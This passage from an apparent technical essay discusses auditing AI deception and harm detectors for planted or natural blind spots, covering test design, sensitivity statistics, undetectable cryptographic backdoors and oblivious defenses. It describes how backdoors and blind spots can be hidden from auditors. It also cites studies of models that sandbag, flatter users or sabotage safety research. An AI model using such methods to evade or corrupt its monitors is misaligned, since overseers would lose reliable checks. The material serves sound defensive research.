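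The test setup also must not reveal the planted blind spot to the auditor. Liu and Yang let a language model query medical predictors through a tool, and before the first run they noticed that the tool's error messages exposed the layer of code containing the planted flaw. In a test of detectors, file dates or small differences in running time could also expose the flaw.

### Fourteen finds out of twenty

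Suppose the planters in the running example build 20 detectors with one planted blind spot each and 20 with none, and the auditors find 14 of the 20 blind spots (the figures are invented).

| Size of blind spot | Recall inside it about 5% | Recall inside it about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of deceptive responses | 5 of 5 found | 4 of 5 found |
| 1% of deceptive responses | 4 of 5 found | 1 of 5 found |

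The audit's sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. The estimates for individual cells are much less certain. Finding five out of five blind spots is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, and finding one out of five is compatible with anything from 4% to 62%. With 80 planted blind spots and the same success rate, the overall interval would narrow to 59% to 79%.

Auditing the same detector several times adds less evidence than auditing more detectors. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 predictors and had the language model audit each predictor three times. The model found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs, but the three runs on a predictor always agreed, so the detection rate should be calculated from 23 of 24 predictors, which gives an interval of 80% to 99%.

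Human auditors are harder to test that many times, because a team that has learned the answers can't retake the test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team audit ten language models for deliberate underperformance, and concluded that a game this small can't provide detection rates.

The auditors also report blind spots in two of the 20 sound detectors. Ordinary training can leave blind spots that the planters overlooked, so the planters test both descriptions on fresh cases. Recall is normal in both, so they count two false alarms, a rate of 10% (interval 3% to 30%).

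### How much a clean audit should change the estimate

Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a detector has a blind spot of the kind planted. Let *s* be the audit's sensitivity and *f* the share of sound detectors in which it reports a blind spot. If the audit finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The table uses a false-alarm rate of 10% and three values for sensitivity: the estimate from the planted test and the two ends of its interval.

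| Probability before the audit | After a clean audit, sensitivity 48% | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| 50% | 37% | 25% | 14% |
| 80% | 70% | 57% | 40% |

About half of the guard models in the three benchmarks discussed earlier were at least 20 points weaker in some broad category than overall, so assuming a 50% chance of a blind spot before the audit is not especially pessimistic. An audit that finds nothing would lower that chance to 25%, which may still be too high for a detector that guards against catastrophic misuse.

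Sensitivity also differs between kinds of blind spot, which a single figure doesn't show. The auditors found only one in five of the small, shallow ones. At that rate, a clean audit lowers a 50% probability that the detector has a blind spot of that kind to only 47%.

The calculation treats a detector as having one blind spot or none. If it had two and the audit's chances of finding each were independent, the audit would miss both only 9% of the time. But those chances may not be independent. When Plumb and colleagues planted more blind spots in a classifier, every method they tested found a smaller share of them, often because it merged several into one.

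### Why planted blind spots may be easier to find

People who plant a blind spot choose a subcategory they can describe, so another person can probably describe it too. A natural blind spot may be harder to describe, such as omissions in long reports that also sound apologetic. A detector trained on omissions mislabelled as honest has to learn to recognise omissions, so a clustering algorithm may easily find them as a group in its activations. If omissions are instead left out of the training data, nothing in training teaches the detector to group them.

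The auditors also know that some detectors have planted faults, and they may know what kind. Liu and Yang named the three kinds of fault in their prompt but didn't disclose that they had planted any. Most of the faults were large, and the one the language model missed was the smallest of its kind.

A simple test setting can raise the success rate further. Plumb and colleagues planted blind spots by mislabelling, both in their drawings and in photographs of everyday scenes, and ran four slice-discovery methods on the drawings and then on the photographs.

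| Method | Planted blind spots found, drawings | Planted blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

The drop is steep even though the researchers used a looser definition of finding a blind spot for the photographs. Spotlight also fell from second place to third, so testing on artificial data can lead an auditor to choose the wrong method.

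Audits of language models show that success also depends on how the fault was planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. Its average success rate across different sets of tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviours from documents describing them. The rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and had been penalised for confessing in further training. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the study doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

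Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that make planted faults artificially easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations on random, unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning. The differences alone often revealed what the training had been about. An AI investigator that saw them was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces. Whoever plants a blind spot should therefore mix ordinary cases into the training data, and should give auditors a copy of the detector from before the planting only if a real audit would include one.

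Planting a blind spot can also make an audit harder by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 small models that other researchers had trained to have odd habits. A tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words revealed the habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). As a remedy, Wang, Bau and Wallace averaged the altered model's weights with those of the original. Changing the proportions of that average in a guard model might also produce blind spots of different depths, though whoever plants them would have to measure each one.

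None of these studies compares planted and natural blind spots directly, so nobody knows how large the difference is for detectors. A cautious reader can assume, for example, that the audit finds natural blind spots half as often as planted ones, or 35% of the time. A clean result then lowers a 50% probability of a blind spot only to 42%.

### The limits of testing by inputs alone

Many audits consist only of running cases through a detector and looking at the verdicts. If a blind spot makes up a share *m* of the cases, the chance that *n* random draws all miss it is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*m*, because ln 20 ≈ 3.

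If omissions make up 2% of deceptive responses, a random sample of 150 deceptive responses has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the auditors draw from all responses, and omissions are one in 50,000 as in the earlier example, they need 150,000. A single omission would also look like any other response the detector missed. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least five, so that someone might notice a pattern, the auditors need about 9/*m* draws, or some 460,000 responses.

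Building the cases deliberately avoids this problem, but only for subcategories that a person or an algorithm has already described. A search that adapts to the detector's scores helps when cases near the blind spot score slightly lower than usual, because it can follow the falling scores towards the blind spot. It gets no such guidance if scores stay normal right up to the edge.

Someone who plants a blind spot can choose one with exactly these properties. In *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), poisoned training data produced safety classifiers that missed a chosen kind of content. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026), human auditors fully identified only 17% of the flaws deliberately put into AI safety experiments.

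### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious developer can plant one in any classifier so that no efficient test of inputs and outputs will find it.

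The proof relies on digital signatures. A signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The signature on an ordinary input is invalid, so the classifier gives its usual answer. A valid signature triggers the hidden mechanism, which changes the answer. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

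The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. It also assumes that the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. The construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the classifier's code or weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden from auditors who have all the weights and the training data, but only for networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and never changed by training. The developer draws those weights from a rigged distribution. In one version, telling this distribution from an unrigged one is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that newer encryption methods also rely on. The proof doesn't cover a guard model built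 on an LLM, which has many trained layers, or a linear probe, which has no hidden layer of its own.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) relaxes some of these limits. It extends the idea to networks with many layers, and even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell the altered networks from unaltered ones. Someone with the key can take any input and find a very different one that gets almost the same output. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. The paper also shows that, for the earlier lattice-based backdoor, people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as those found with it.

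Another line of work covers language models, but it depends on a way of scrambling programs that remains impractical, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). Testing inputs and outputs, then, can't rule out a backdoor in today's detectors. It is less clear whether someone could hide one in a practical guard model from an auditor who has the weights.

These proofs concern backdoors planted by malicious developers. Inputs that trigger such a backdoor practically never occur by accident, so it does no harm until someone uses the key. An accidental blind spot on omissions isn't hidden by a key, so auditors can find it by testing the detector on omissions they write.

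### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) asked whether a user could remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their method comes from older work on self-correcting programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. All three calls are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the correct sum. This works even if the program is wrong about *x* + *y*, because the user never runs it on *x* and *y* directly.

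The 2024 paper proves that similar methods work for some machine-learning models, without access to the weights or assumptions about how someone may have tampered with the model. The methods do assume that the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Nobody has shown that the labels "deceptive" and "harmful" follow such a pattern in text, and there is no obvious way to disguise a response with random text and then cancel out the disguise. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

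A simpler idea is to test several slightly altered versions of an input and take a vote. The 2022 paper shows that this works when the alterations are random noise larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. The 2024 paper argues that an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of an input, which makes every vote wrong. The same problem applies to accidental blind spots, since paraphrasing an omission produces another omission, which falls in the same blind spot.

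### What other kinds of access add

Auditors with access to the training data can look for gaps before they run any tests. In the running example, they could have a language model sort the training examples by type of deception. If they found only 12 omissions among 50,000 deceptive responses, or hundreds of omissions labeled "honest", they would know to test omissions first. Methods such as InfEmbed also need the training data. But a detector can have a planted blind spot even if its training data are clean. In the lattice-based backdoor, the developer follows the normal training procedure on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers.

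Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from and who labelled it. If one supplier's labels turn out to be wrong, the auditors can use the record to find that supplier's other examples. With the record and the training code, they can also retrain the detector and compare the two versions, which takes little computing power for a linear probe. If the auditors' probe catches omissions and the developer's doesn't, the developer may not have trained theirs as described. Random starting points can also cause this difference, so the auditors should train several copies with random seeds they choose themselves. If all the copies miss omissions too, the cause is probably the data or the design.

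Retraining a large guard model costs much more. The 2022 paper suggests that the developer could instead prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed training procedure with properly random numbers. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof offers little protection to a customer who relies on the developer to choose the procedure.

A second, independently built detector helps find misses in real traffic, where omissions are too rare for random checks. Suppose a model produces a million responses, of which 1,000 are deceptive, and 20 of those are omissions. The first detector misses 19 of the omissions. The second catches 60% of omissions and flags 2% of honest responses. If the two make independent errors, only the second detector will flag about 20,000 responses, and about 11 of these will be omissions that the first one missed. Reviewers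 reading these responses would find one such omission in roughly every 1,700, compared with one in 50,000 if they read responses at random.

The second detector can also catch inputs that exploit a backdoor in the first, even if nobody can detect the backdoor itself, because a key to one detector doesn't normally work on another. But it can't reveal a weakness that both detectors have, such as the blindness to one form of obfuscation that most systems in BELLS-O shared. Detectors are more likely to share a weakness if they share training data, an underlying language model or a team of labellers, so the two should ideally differ in all of these.
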